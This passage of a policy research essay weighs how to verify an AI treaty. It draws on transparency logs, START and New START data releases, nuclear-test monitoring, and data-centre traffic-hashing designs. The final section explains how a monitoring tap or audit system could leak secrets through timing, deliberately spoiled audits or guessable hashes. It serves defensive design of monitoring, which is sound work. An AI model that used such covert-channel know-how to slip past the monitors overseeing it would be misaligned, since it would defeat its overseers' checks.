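So a system can have a complete privacy proof and still reveal its workload. Suppose a data centre logs 400 jobs on Monday and 4,000 on Tuesday. Under a definition like this one, publishing both numbers doesn't violate the privacy guarantee, because the designers included them in the leakage function. A messaging company can accept this, since the total reveals little about any one of its millions of users. A treaty log may cover only a few laboratories, and they may want to hide the total itself. Its designers would need a leakage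 function that leaves out the true count and a log that satisfies it, perhaps by adding dummy entries.

### A draft for logs that never leave their operator

The closest match to a data centre's needs is *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an internet draft dated 31 August 2026. Internet drafts are working documents that expire within six months, and this one is a single author's proposal. It is meant for organisations that produce large numbers of signed records, including receipts for the actions of AI agents. These organisations can't publish private records, and registering thousands of records a day with a central service would be slow and expensive.

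Under the draft, the operator keeps the records and the log in its building and releases only signed checkpoints. It should add each record's hash to the log as soon as the record exists, because an operator that waits until the end of the month can choose which records to include. At intervals it signs a checkpoint containing the log's current size and summary hash, the size and summary hash from the previous checkpoint, and the time.

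Publishing checkpoints is optional, but an operator that does so must declare the longest interval it will allow between them, so that others can notice a missing one. It must also name its witnesses, and a witness it runs itself does not count. It may not claim outside support for any entry added since the last witnessed checkpoint.

Mih distinguishes two kinds of witness. Some only record that a checkpoint existed at a certain time. Others also compare it with the last one they accepted, and only these can catch a fork. A treaty secretariat that filed every checkpoint without comparing them would have no protection against two versions of the log. Mih also recommends that witnesses keep all past checkpoints, whereas the C2SP protocol requires them to remember only the latest. The full series is better evidence in a dispute, but it also records the site's activity over time.

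Under the draft, an inspector could ask for every record between two positions in the log and confirm that the operator has handed over the complete set. She could also limit backdating, because an entry must have existed by the time of the first witnessed checkpoint that covers it. The operator can therefore backdate a record by no more than the declared interval plus the witness's delay.

Mih acknowledges that witnesses cannot rule out false records or a second log kept in private. He writes that a checkpoint reveals the log's size and cadence "and nothing else", but for a research site those two facts already reveal a lot. Each checkpoint includes the previous size, so a single leaked copy shows how many entries the operator added in the latest interval. An outsider would need two C2SP checkpoints to learn the same thing. The draft lets operators add dummy entries where the count is sensitive,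 but it doesn't define how.

### What carries over to a treaty log

Witness cosigning would work in a treaty with few changes. Two rival states could each run a witness and refuse any checkpoint that lacked both signatures. A fork would then need the help of both witnesses. This weakens the case for publication, since the parties could prevent most forks without publishing anything. Publication would still help if the two governments colluded, or if one stayed quiet about a checkpoint its witness had refused.

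Messaging directories also depend on users checking their own entries. Users know which keys are theirs, while auditors do not. An app can check its owner's entry automatically, so a company that inserts a false key risks being caught by the person it is trying to deceive. A treaty log lacks this check because no member of the public has an entry in a state's research log.

A few people could partly fill that role. An inspector who has seen a record on site could keep its hash and later demand an inclusion proof for it. A foreign company that rents chips in the data centre knows which jobs it ran and could check whether the log describes them correctly. A journalist with a leaked record could also ask for a proof, but if the log used a VRF, she would depend on the operator to answer.

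None of them would be likely to notice a secret run that the operator never logged. A messaging company can't use a false key without showing it to somebody, but a laboratory can train a model without showing anyone a log entry.

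## START I and New START: detailed arms data published, then restricted

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Two treaties between Washington and Moscow required each side to send the other a detailed inventory of its long-range nuclear forces every six months. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, was in force from 1994 to 2009. New START took effect in 2011. The inventories were similar, but under START I outsiders could obtain most of the data on both countries. New START did not guarantee them any data, and it let each government publish only three totals about the other's forces.

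These inventories were plain declarations with no hashes or proofs, and the other side checked them with inspectors and satellites. They are therefore poor evidence about forks, but good evidence about what outsiders can work out from a rival state's numbers and who ends up controlling publication.

### What START I let the public see

START I's Memorandum of Understanding listed each side's weapons. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, it had four sections and ten annexes. The sections gave national totals and the number of warheads that each type of missile or bomber counted for. The annexes broke the totals down by base and gave the technical characteristics of each weapon, as well as the flight routes for inspectors' aircraft. The first edition described both arsenals as of 1 September 1990. Each side then had to send a full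 update within 30 days of the end of every six-month period, and report individual changes within five days. Either side could challenge the other's data later, because receiving a figure did not mean accepting it.

Article VIII of START I, reproduced in the State Department's *START Treaty*, let each side publish all the 1990 data, including the other side's, except the coordinates and site diagrams they had exchanged. In May 1994 the parties agreed to an annex on releasing information from later reports, which appears in the State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002). A separate annex, in the State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, covered the measurements that missiles transmit during test flights.

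| What one side had reported | When the other side could publish it |
|---|---|
| Six-monthly updates, new bases, destroyed weapons | After three months |
| Movements of mobile missiles, major bomber exercises | After three months, unless the reporting side objected |
| Accidental losses, flight tests | Never |
| Coordinates, inspectors' names | Never |
| Test-flight measurements | Only by agreement |

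So the negotiators protected information about missile movements more than missile counts. Either government could publish the number of missiles at a base after three months, but a state could keep its missile movements secret for as long as it liked, perhaps because a record of movements reveals routines and readiness. A series of checkpoints would reveal something about both.

A treaty log could copy this rule and release checkpoints after three months unless the operator objected. But an operator that had forked its log would be the most likely to object.

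In practice, the public got the data less freely than the rules allowed. According to *New START Data Exchange* (2011) by Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), both governments released totals twice a year. The United States supplied copies of the full unclassified memorandum on request but did not publish it. Kristensen was told this was because Russia objected. Anyone who received a copy could post it online, as he did with the final edition of July 2009, so the decision not to publish can't have kept much secret.

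### New START's rule on release

New START lets each party, the United States and Russia, publish "data related to its respective strategic offensive arms". To publish the other's data, a party needs agreement in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that handles the treaty's day-to-day business. The exceptions are three totals for each country, which "may be released to the public by the Parties". These are the number of deployed missiles and bombers, the number of warheads that count towards the limit, and the number of deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers.

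Because the text says "may", neither government had to publish even the totals.

Meanwhile, the governments received better data on warheads. START I had assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many a missile carried, while New START counted the actual warheads on each missile. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each side declared the number at every missile and submarine base open to inspection, and inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads.

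Neither government seems to have explained in public why outsiders should get less than before. Rose Gottemoeller, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, had promised that the warhead totals would be public. But after the first exchange, in early 2011, a US official told Kristensen, "All exchanges are classified and will not be subject to release." The official added that some very general numbers might come out after at least six months, if at all. Kristensen (2011) quotes Andrei Nesterenko of the Russian foreign ministry, who said in May 2010 that Russia could consider publishing totals once the treaty was in force. Kristensen reports the earlier Russian objections second-hand and gives no reasons for them.

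American arms control groups protested. Reif and Estanislau (2011), in *The Importance of Nuclear Transparency*, accepted that the exact locations of missile silos should stay secret, but saw no reason to withhold less sensitive data that the government had released before. Kristensen asked why the Kremlin should deny the rest of the world what it already shared with the Pentagon. A defender of secrecy could answer that the rest of the world includes China and other nuclear states, which had offered nothing in return. Kristensen thought openness would make it easier to bring those states into later negotiations. A treaty log would probably start the same argument about countries that do AI research but have not joined the treaty.

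### What outsiders inferred from six numbers

The State Department's *New START* page dates the first release to 1 June 2011. It gave the position in February:

| | Limit from February 2018 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
| Warheads counted | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Kristensen subtracted Russia's 521 from 865 and concluded that it had 344 non-deployed delivery vehicles, mainly retired land-based missiles. This interpretation is doubtful because, under the treaty, the 521 counts missiles and bombers, while the 865 counts launchers and bombers. A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires a missile, and it normally counts as deployed when it holds one. A retired missile in a warehouse would not appear in either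 total, so the 344 should be mostly launchers without missiles, plus some bombers.

For the United States, he assumed that 450 land-based and 288 submarine missiles were deployed. Subtracting them from the total of 882 left 144 bombers. By September the total had fallen to 822, and in *New START Data* he suggested that the drop of 60 probably came from bombers that the Air Force had stripped of their nuclear equipment, which would leave 84 bombers.

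On 1 December 2011, the State Department published detailed US data for September. The 822 consisted of 448 land-based missiles, 249 submarine missiles and 125 bombers. The subtraction had given a figure 41 bombers too low, about a third of the real number, because 39 of the assumed submarine missiles and two of the land-based ones were not deployed on the day of the count. With only a total, even a specialist who knew American forces well could get the breakdown wrong.

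Russia published no such breakdown that could correct estimates of its forces. Between February and September, its warhead count rose by 29, to 1,566, while the number of its deployed missiles and bombers fell by five. Kristensen wrote that it was impossible to see where the change had happened. He thought part of it came from new RS-24 missiles, which carry three warheads each, while Russia was also retiring SS-25s, which carry one.

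He was stuck because more than one combination of changes could explain the reported drop of five missiles and increase of 29 warheads. Russia could have removed 22 SS-25s and added 17 RS-24s (51 − 22 = 29 more warheads). It could also have removed 18 SS-25s, added five RS-24s and loaded eight four-warhead missiles onto a submarine (15 + 32 − 18 = 29). START I's breakdown by missile type would have distinguished between the two.

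A log operator that published only monthly totals would get similar protection. Outsiders would know that activity had risen but not what kind, and they might assume the worst. The Russian increase took the count 16 above the limit that would apply from 2018, and nobody outside the two governments could tell whether this was a temporary effect of replacing old missiles or the start of a build-up.

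The totals helped analysts test estimates they had made from other evidence. Kristensen and his colleagues had put Russia's deployed missiles and bombers at 534, only 13 too high, and their estimate of American warheads was off by four. But Kristensen warned that uncertainty about the makeup of the forces could grow if later releases gave as little detail.

### One government publishes alone

The December release did not need Russian consent because it covered only American weapons. It followed a public appeal in May by FAS and three former US officials, but the appeal may have had little effect. By the time of the first release, the government had told Kristensen it planned to publish more later in the year.

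The detailed data helped show how the force was deployed, as well as its size. Kristensen worked out that three of the 14 American missile submarines had no missiles aboard on 1 September and that a fourth was only partly loaded, so ten were ready to deploy. A satellite photograph of the base at Bangor, Washington, taken 12 days before the count, showed three submarines in port. He concluded that the other five based there were at sea, with 120 missiles and an estimated 540 warheads.

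A table of missiles by base had therefore become evidence of readiness. The United States evidently accepted this, perhaps because the figures were three months old and submarines regularly enter and leave port. Site-by-site counts from an AI log could be combined with satellite images or power data in the same way to estimate how fast research is moving.

Russia does not seem to have followed the American example, and New START barred the United States from publishing Russia's detailed data without its agreement. The same rule would work badly for checkpoints. If a state privately showed its rival one version of its log and then published another, the rival would discover the fork. But under a rule like New START's, the rival could not publish its own copy without the forking state's agreement. Under START I's rule for six-monthly updates, the rival could publish it after three months.

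A state's right to publish the checkpoints it has received therefore matters more for catching forks than its right to publish its own. A treaty could grant the right to publish received checkpoints even if the parties normally kept all checkpoints among themselves. The threat of release might then deter a fork without giving outsiders a regular view of research activity.

### After Russia's suspension

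On 28 February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia notified the United States that it was suspending New START and stopped sending data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own 1 March update in response. From 1 June it also withheld notices about individual missiles and launchers, according to the *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*.

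In May 2023, between those two steps, the United States published its own totals anyway, with Russia's column marked as not provided. It was by then withholding the detailed inventory from Russia. Teasdale (2023) argued in *U.S. Release of Nuclear Data Promotes New START Transparency Amid Nuclear Tension* that the release would prevent Russia from portraying the United States as equally responsible for the decline of arms control. This is a diplomatic benefit, but the article offers no evidence that the release changed anyone's view.

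The United States kept publishing its own totals after the data exchange stopped because it needed nobody's cooperation to do so, but those totals could not make up for the missing Russian data. In its report covering 2024, the State Department said it could not certify that Russia was complying. It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but thought that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

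Russia still said it would respect the limits, but the United States lacked the base-by-base data, the notices of missiles going in and out of service, and the chance to count warheads on a missile of its choice. A published Russian total would have helped little, because the United States had no inspectors in Russia to check it. The department conceded that even the full set of measures would have left some uncertainty.

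New START was to last ten years, with one extension of at most five, so it could run no later than 5 February 2026. After that, the treaty no longer required either government to give the other data, and each chose what to publish about itself. It is unclear whether either has published totals since.

### Whether publication exposed a violation

Reif and Estanislau report Kristensen's view that the START I memorandum allowed outsiders to monitor compliance. They give no example of a violation caught this way, and neither does Kristensen in his 2011 articles on the data. The State Department's findings against Russia concern cancelled inspections, missing reports and intelligence in a classified annex, and do not rest on published figures.

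Some published figures exceeded a treaty limit. In the 1990 data, the Soviet Union declared 37 fixed launchers for test missiles, against a limit of 25. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* noted that the Soviet Union would have to destroy 12 of them before START I took effect. Four of the six totals in the first New START release also exceeded that treaty's limits, as did Russia's count of 1,566 warheads in September 2011. None of these figures was a violation, because the limits did not yet apply. The other government had each figure before the public did.

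This is unsurprising for a system of declarations. A government hiding missiles from its rival would leave them out of the inventory, so the published copy would omit them too. Outsiders could expose the lie only with their own evidence, such as satellite photographs or, for nuclear tests, seismometer readings. The United States and Russia had inspectors and far better satellites than any research group, so there was probably little left for the public to find.

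Publication did more for domestic debate. Kristensen could show that the United States had removed only ten warheads from its count in seven months, and that part of the apparent reduction in bombers probably came from aircraft that no longer had a nuclear mission. Legislators and voters could then check official claims about disarmament against the numbers. They needed more than the six totals of June 2011 to do this, but not details of every base.

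An outsider who kept the missile tables from 2009 and 2011 could compare the numbers but could not prove that a government had quietly revised its earlier records. With two checkpoints and a consistency proof, an outsider could check for such revisions without access to the underlying data.

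## Nuclear test monitoring: restricted official data beside open networks

Analysts of New START had to rely on what the two governments declared. Outsiders can monitor nuclear tests more independently, because an underground explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments in other countries can record. Governments get data from an official network that is mostly closed to the public, but anyone can download readings from many of the seismometers that universities and geological surveys run to study earthquakes.

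The official network, the International Monitoring System, serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, and 188 states had signed it by November 2026, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). It is not in force because it needs nine more ratifications from a list of 44 states. Meanwhile, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the network provisionally. In a February statement, the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities of a planned 337. The facilities record waves in rock, sea and air, and collect radioactive particles and gases, called radionuclides.

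### Who receives the data

Each host country operates the stations on its territory and sends their data to Vienna. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the data belong to the member states, and every signatory may have all of them, raw or analysed. Article II of the treaty, reproduced by Nuke Watch, requires each party to "treat as confidential" whatever it receives in confidence. These rules exclude journalists, companies and most scientists, as well as states that never signed, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea.

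This is close to the parties-only arrangement, except that the parties include nearly every government in the world. Anyone who wanted to pass off false data would have to convince many rival states at once, and any of them might expose it publicly. In an AI treaty between two or three states, the same rule would let far fewer governments see the checkpoints.

Researchers can get some of the data under contract. The terms in CTBTO's *vDec* admit organisations rather than individuals, and each organisation may name at most three people to request data. They receive only what an approved project needs, for a set area and period, and may not share the data or publish them in raw form. The policy behind these terms, CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), also requires researchers to submit any publication in advance and gives CTBTO five working days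 to object. The policy excludes bulletins that apply event screening, which separates events that look natural from those that might be explosions. A researcher could use the data to improve detection methods, but could hardly use them to accuse a state of cheating.

Tsunami warning centres need data within minutes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the member states made a separate exception that lets these centres receive readings from relevant stations almost immediately. The parties to an AI treaty could make a similar exception for a few outside readers with a defined job, without opening the log's checkpoints to everyone.

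A host country can also publish data from its own stations, much as the United States published its missile inventory. According to *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System*, data from the underwater-sound stations on Australian, British and American territory has been available to anyone since 2014. The paper also identifies open seismic stations that can partly substitute for closed ones.

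### One explosion, several estimates

North Korea carried out its sixth nuclear test at 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017 and announced it the same day. The CTBTO (2017) reported in findings dated 7 September that signatories had received the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later. The public also got information quickly. A same-day statement from the CTBTO (2017) gave a first location, and 38 North's *Sixth Nuclear Test Detected at Punggye-ri, Declared to be a Hydrogen Bomb* (2017) collected early magnitudes from several agencies, including the US Geological Survey (USGS) and NORSAR, a Norwegian research organisation that later revised its figure in *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*.

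| Estimate | When it appeared | Magnitude | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| USGS, first | 3 September | 5.2 | – |
| USGS, revised | Soon afterwards | 6.3 | 41.343° N, 129.036° E (preliminary) |
| CTBTO, first | 3 September | 5.8 | 41.3° N, 129.1° E |
| NORSAR, first | 3 September | 5.8 | – |
| CTBTO, revised | By 7 September | 6.1 | – |
| NORSAR, revised | Later | 6.1 | – |

One full step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the first USGS figure corresponded to about one-twelfth the ground motion of the revised figure. But the revised figure was closer to the CTBTO's later estimate than the CTBTO's own first estimate was. Neither outside agency was wholly independent of governments. The USGS is a US government agency, and NORSAR also runs Norway's stations in the official network.

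The treaty organisation's reviewed bulletin used data from 125 stations and placed the explosion at 41.321° N, 129.035° E, with an error area of 110 km². Later modelling of waves recorded in the region placed it about 3 km away, with an uncertainty of about half a kilometre in each direction.

Seismologists can get this precision without an instrument near the site. The Seismological Society of America's *Explosion, Collapse, Earthquakes* describes how Zhao and colleagues located the 2017 explosion relative to North Korea's first test, whose location they knew from satellite images of the damaged ground.

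In a simplified example with invented numbers, two stations lie on opposite sides of the test site. Waves from the first explosion reached station A 20.0 seconds before station B, and waves from the new one reached A 19.6 seconds before B. The waves travel at 8 km per second, so moving the explosion 1 km towards B makes them arrive 0.125 seconds later at A and 0.125 seconds earlier at B, which shrinks the gap by 0.25 seconds. The gap shrank by 0.4 seconds, so the new explosion was 1.6 km closer to B. Because both sets of waves crossed almost the same rock, most errors in the assumed speed cancel out.

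Estimates of the bomb's power differed much more. NORSAR estimated 250 kilotons (equivalent to 250,000 tons of TNT), while *Source Characteristics of North Korea's 3 September 2017 Nuclear Test* gave 109 kilotons, plus or minus 49. The open evidence established that a large explosion had occurred at the test site, but not how powerful the bomb was.

It was also an easy case, since the explosion was huge and North Korea had announced it. In February 2026 the United States claimed that China had carried out a secret test near Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the evidence was a magnitude 2.75 event recorded at a station in Kazakhstan. A US official saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR agreed that the waves were consistent with an explosion, but thought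 a weak signal from a single station could not rule out a natural event. The CTBTO had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart but could not determine the cause. They were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which its network can identify a test.

CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports that a search of several geological databases found no seismic event at the site on the day of the alleged test, and that satellite images were inconclusive. Publishing data therefore does not guarantee that outsiders can resolve a dispute, especially when the signal is too small to appear in the usual catalogues.

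### The Russian stations in August 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at the Nyonoksa weapons test site, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. The accident was not a nuclear test, but the official network's radionuclide stations could have detected particles from it, and their mix might have revealed what kind of device had exploded.

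Several of Russia's seven radionuclide stations stopped transmitting after the 2019 Nyonoksa accident. The University of Vienna paper *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* compares the stoppages with a CTBTO simulation of where the wind would have carried the plume.

| Station | Plume expected | Transmission stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August |
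| Kirov | 11 August | 10 August |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August |
| Bilibino | Possibly 15–18 August | 13 August |
| Peleduy | Not given | Probably by 13 August |

The Peleduy date is an inference from two sources. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of the seven stations were still sending data by 13 August, and Peleduy is the fifth station named in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019).

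The public heard nothing about this until 18 August, eight days after the first stoppages. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, told the Wall Street Journal that the Dubna and Kirov stations had stopped (Gordon, 2019, *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast*). Zerbo also posted the plume simulation on Twitter. The next day the CTBTO confirmed that two more stations had stopped.

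Russia first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that sending data was voluntary and that the accident was outside the organisation's mandate. Webb adds that Russia accused the CTBTO of meddling by sharing information with the public. *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) quotes a CTBTO spokesperson who accepted part of Ryabkov's legal argument, saying that data sharing was "not binding" while the treaty was not in force.

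Also on 20 August, Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again and sending the missing data. He praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators, according to Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019).

A deliberate shutdown looks more likely than the network fault Russia claimed, because Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo, the three stations nearest the plume's path, stopped on or just before the day it was due. Bilibino and Peleduy fit this explanation less well, since both are thousands of kilometres from the accident. Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, describes a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would fail independently within days of each other. His calculation doesn't rule out a fault in a shared network, which could stop several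 stations at once.

Outsiders could reason this way because they knew that data were due. The CTBTO's website listed the seven stations, so a reader could see that four or five silent ones made up most of the Russian network. But only the signatories could see the data feed, so the public depended on Zerbo to learn that the stations had stopped sending data.

A treaty log would have the same problem if its checkpoints went only to the parties. The treaty could require a public list of logs showing when each checkpoint was due and whether it had arrived. That would reveal an interruption without disclosing the number of entries or the root hash. The list would not expose a fork, because an operator could send two conflicting checkpoints on time. It would also require a declared interval between checkpoints, as in Mih's draft.

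The AI treaty would also have to make delivery compulsory. Russia could say that sharing its data was voluntary because the test-ban treaty was not yet in force, so outsiders could draw attention to the missing data but could not show that Russia had breached an obligation.

### Citizens as inspectors

Other outsiders studied the accident without the CTBTO's data. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute used satellite images and ship-tracking records, which showed a Rosatom ship used to carry nuclear cargo near the site. They concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the Kremlin's spokesman later appeared to confirm this.

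Work like this is part of what arms control specialists call societal verification, in which the public helps to check compliance. The physicist Joseph Rotblat developed the idea in *Societal Verification* (1993). He thought technical inspections were good enough for reducing large arsenals, but that in a world without nuclear weapons, a state could gain a great deal by hiding a few, and inspectors might miss them. He therefore wanted citizens to report violations by their own governments to an international authority, and national laws to protect those who did.

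Rose Gottemoeller, the American arms control official who had promised to publish New START's warhead totals, revived the idea with newer technology. Bansak (2012) quotes her suggestion that sensors in mobile phones might one day let citizens help detect treaty violations. He lists other possibilities, including computer searches of social media and formal systems for whistleblowers, but finds it hard to be "completely sanguine" about their prospects.

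False alarms would be a problem. If a million volunteers each sent one mistaken report every ten years, inspectors would receive about 270 a day. Requiring reports from several phones at once would remove most random errors, but a quarry blast could shake all the phones together, and a rumour could prompt thousands of people to report the same thing. A cautious inspectorate would treat such reports as leads to follow up. *Redefining Societal Verification*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, similarly presents social media and commercial satellite images as additions to government monitoring.

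A cheating government might also flood the system with false reports to bury a true one, and a rival government might fake evidence to provoke an inspection. Comparing reports with satellite images or other physical evidence helps identify false ones, if someone has that evidence.

Contributors face the greatest danger. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Rotblat's legal protections would help where courts are independent of the government, but a state secretly breaking a treaty would probably ignore them. Analysts abroad who use satellite images run much less risk, but they cannot see inside a building.

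Signed checkpoints avoid some of these problems. Two conflicting signed checkpoints prove a fork, and a rival cannot forge them without the operator's key, so readers wouldn't have to trust an anonymous engineer who supplied them. A checkpoint could still identify her if few people had a copy, so publishing checkpoints would make her safer.

### Measuring an event and reading a statement about it

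The comparison with open seismology is limited because outsiders can measure a nuclear test for themselves. NORSAR recorded North Korea's 2017 test from about 7,360 km away, and North Korea could not stop the waves from reaching Norway. But a checkpoint is the monitored state's own statement about its research, so the state can leave a job out.

The success of open seismology is therefore a weak argument for publishing checkpoints. It is a better argument for letting outsiders measure data centres directly, for example through satellite images or power records. However, it is hard to tell automated research from other computing using these sources.

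The Russian radionuclide stations resemble a treaty log more closely, because the monitored state ran them and could stop their data. In the CTBTO's simulation, the plume stayed almost entirely over Russia and did not reach a foreign station until about 18 August, when it arrived at Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia. The comparison is still imperfect, because the stations sampled air that the operator did not create, and a log has nothing equivalent to that air.

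## Data-centre monitoring designs that send commitments only to a rival verifier

Network traffic might provide evidence that is independent of the operator's own log. The results of a secret computing job are of little use until somebody gets them out of the data centre, so a device on the cables could capture evidence that the log omits.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a Secure Gateway Device that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working draft by Cankaya for MIRI, fits such devices into a larger scheme for checking an agreement between rival states. In both designs, only the operator and the rival's verifier receive the hashes.

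The draft assumes that the operator's government and all its companies may be conspiring to break the agreement, and that the verifier's side may be trying to steal models, code and training data. Neither side can trust a complex chip supplied by the other, so each must be able to check what the other's devices do.

### From a customer's request to an audit

Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model. The question goes to a group of a few hundred AI chips connected to the outside world only through monitored cables.

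1. The question goes in and the answer comes out over the same cable, mixed with file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' traffic.
2. A network tap, which copies everything on the cable, divides the traffic into groups of packets and hashes the contents of each group. It does not distinguish one request from another.
3. The hashes leave over an optical fibre. A splitter sends the same light to the operator and the verifier, and both store the hashes.
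4. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The operator keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it exactly, along with a list that matches hashes to jobs.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. One answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator has to produce the records of both answers.

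Most requests would never reach an audit. In the conference version of the paper, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there were. If the verifier happens to pick the hash that covers the customer's question, the audit in Cankaya's draft works as follows:

1. The verifier sends its challenge over a one-way link into a sealed computer room inside the data centre.
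2. The operator supplies the traffic behind the hash and the details needed to repeat the computation.
3. The room contains at least three computer systems: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one that a third party trusts. Each checks the traffic against the hash and repeats the computation.
4. Each system also screens the job for forbidden uses, and the systems compare their verdicts.
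5. If they agree, a short result goes to both sides. It might repeat only the challenged hashes if all is well, or point to the hashes of suspicious data if not.

An operator that cannot produce traffic matching the hash fails the challenge outright. If the repeated computation gives a different output, or the three systems disagree, an investigation follows, because the cause could be a technical fault. The draft gives no procedure for the investigation.

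This record is stronger than Mih's local log, in which the operator decides what to enter. The operator cannot leave out a job whose results crossed a monitored cable, but it could still run a job whose results stay inside, or use a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. The draft relies on guards, inspections and accounting for chip use to deal with jobs whose results stay inside, and leaves hidden data centres to other methods. The paper on the Secure Gateway Device also discusses at length how to stop the operator hiding messages in permitted traffic, while the draft considers other routes out of the building, such as radio.

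### Limits on what the verifier learns

The tap handles customers' data in readable form, and the operator has no reason to trust it. The operator's main protection is receiving an identical copy of everything the tap sends. If the tap sent part of a stolen file in place of a hash, it would not match the hash the operator calculated. The splitter that makes this copy can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can inspect under a microscope.

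Comparing the contents would miss a message hidden in the timing, for example if the tap sent a hash slightly early to mean 1 and slightly late to mean 0. The operator therefore passes the hashes through its own forwarding equipment, which can release them in batches or at random moments. The equipment also turns the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. Since the verifier has no reason to trust this equipment, a second splitter returns a copy of the forwarded hashes to the verifier's device, which can check that the operator hasn't altered them.

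The tap sends no timestamps, because the last digits of a precise time could carry hidden data and the operator could not check them. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

Faults in the audit room are harder to deal with. The verifier's system could deliberately give a wrong answer so that the three systems disagree and produce no result, which itself sends a message. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per fault and proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum fault rate, above which faults become suspicious. That count may be too low, because the choice of which audit to spoil also carries information. A system can encode ten bits by choosing which one of 1,024 audits to spoil. Ten bits is tiny compared with a model file, but the draft warns that a leak of even a few bits from the audit room could matter.

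The operator must also prevent the verifier from guessing the hashed text. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and read the customer's answer one token at a time. Assuming that about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip, working for a month, could recover meaningful text of up to almost seven tokens per hash. They propose sending at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together, and they consider the problem solved at 100 packets per hash.

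A public checkpoint would carry less of this risk than the verifier's feed, because it would give readers only a root that combines the individual hashes the verifier receives.

### What the number of hashes still shows

Under this design, the verifier collects hashes and their arrival times. If each hash covers 150 packets, twice the traffic produces twice as many hashes. Sending the hashes in batches hides minute-to-minute changes in traffic, but a daily batch still shows the day's total.

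Neither document discusses the fact that an honest tap would reveal the volume of traffic by working as designed. Both treat timing and faults as ways for a dishonest device to leak secrets.

Cankaya and colleagues allow one hash per packet, per group of packets or per time window. They weigh this choice by its effect on storage and audits, though it also determines how much the hashes reveal. One hash a month would take up almost no space, but checking it would mean repeating a month of computation. Cankaya's draft lists the number of packets or bytes per hash as an open question and adds that both sides would have to agree on a fixed scheme.

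A fixed time window would hide the volume, since one hash would arrive every second whether the chips were busy or idle. But audits would take much more computation. The paper assumes that each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second, so one hash from a group of 300 chips would cover 600,000 tokens and take 4,000 times as much computation to check as a hash of 150 tokens.

A hash tree might avoid most of that drawback. The tap could keep hashing small groups of packets but send the verifier only one root per hour. The verifier would supply a random number with each challenge, and the systems in the audit room would use it to choose an entry from the tree. The number of entries would then never have to leave the building. Neither document proposes this, and it would require a more complicated tap than the bare device Cankaya prefers.

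It is also uncertain how much a rival could learn about research from the count. The paper on the Secure Gateway Device focuses on traffic that serves outside customers. A research experiment that runs within one group of chips might send very little through the tap, so a high count could reflect only heavy use of the company's chatbot. A rival could learn more by combining the count with an estimate of the site's power use. If the count fell while power use stayed high, the operator might have moved chips from serving customers to research.

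### Manifests and signed roots

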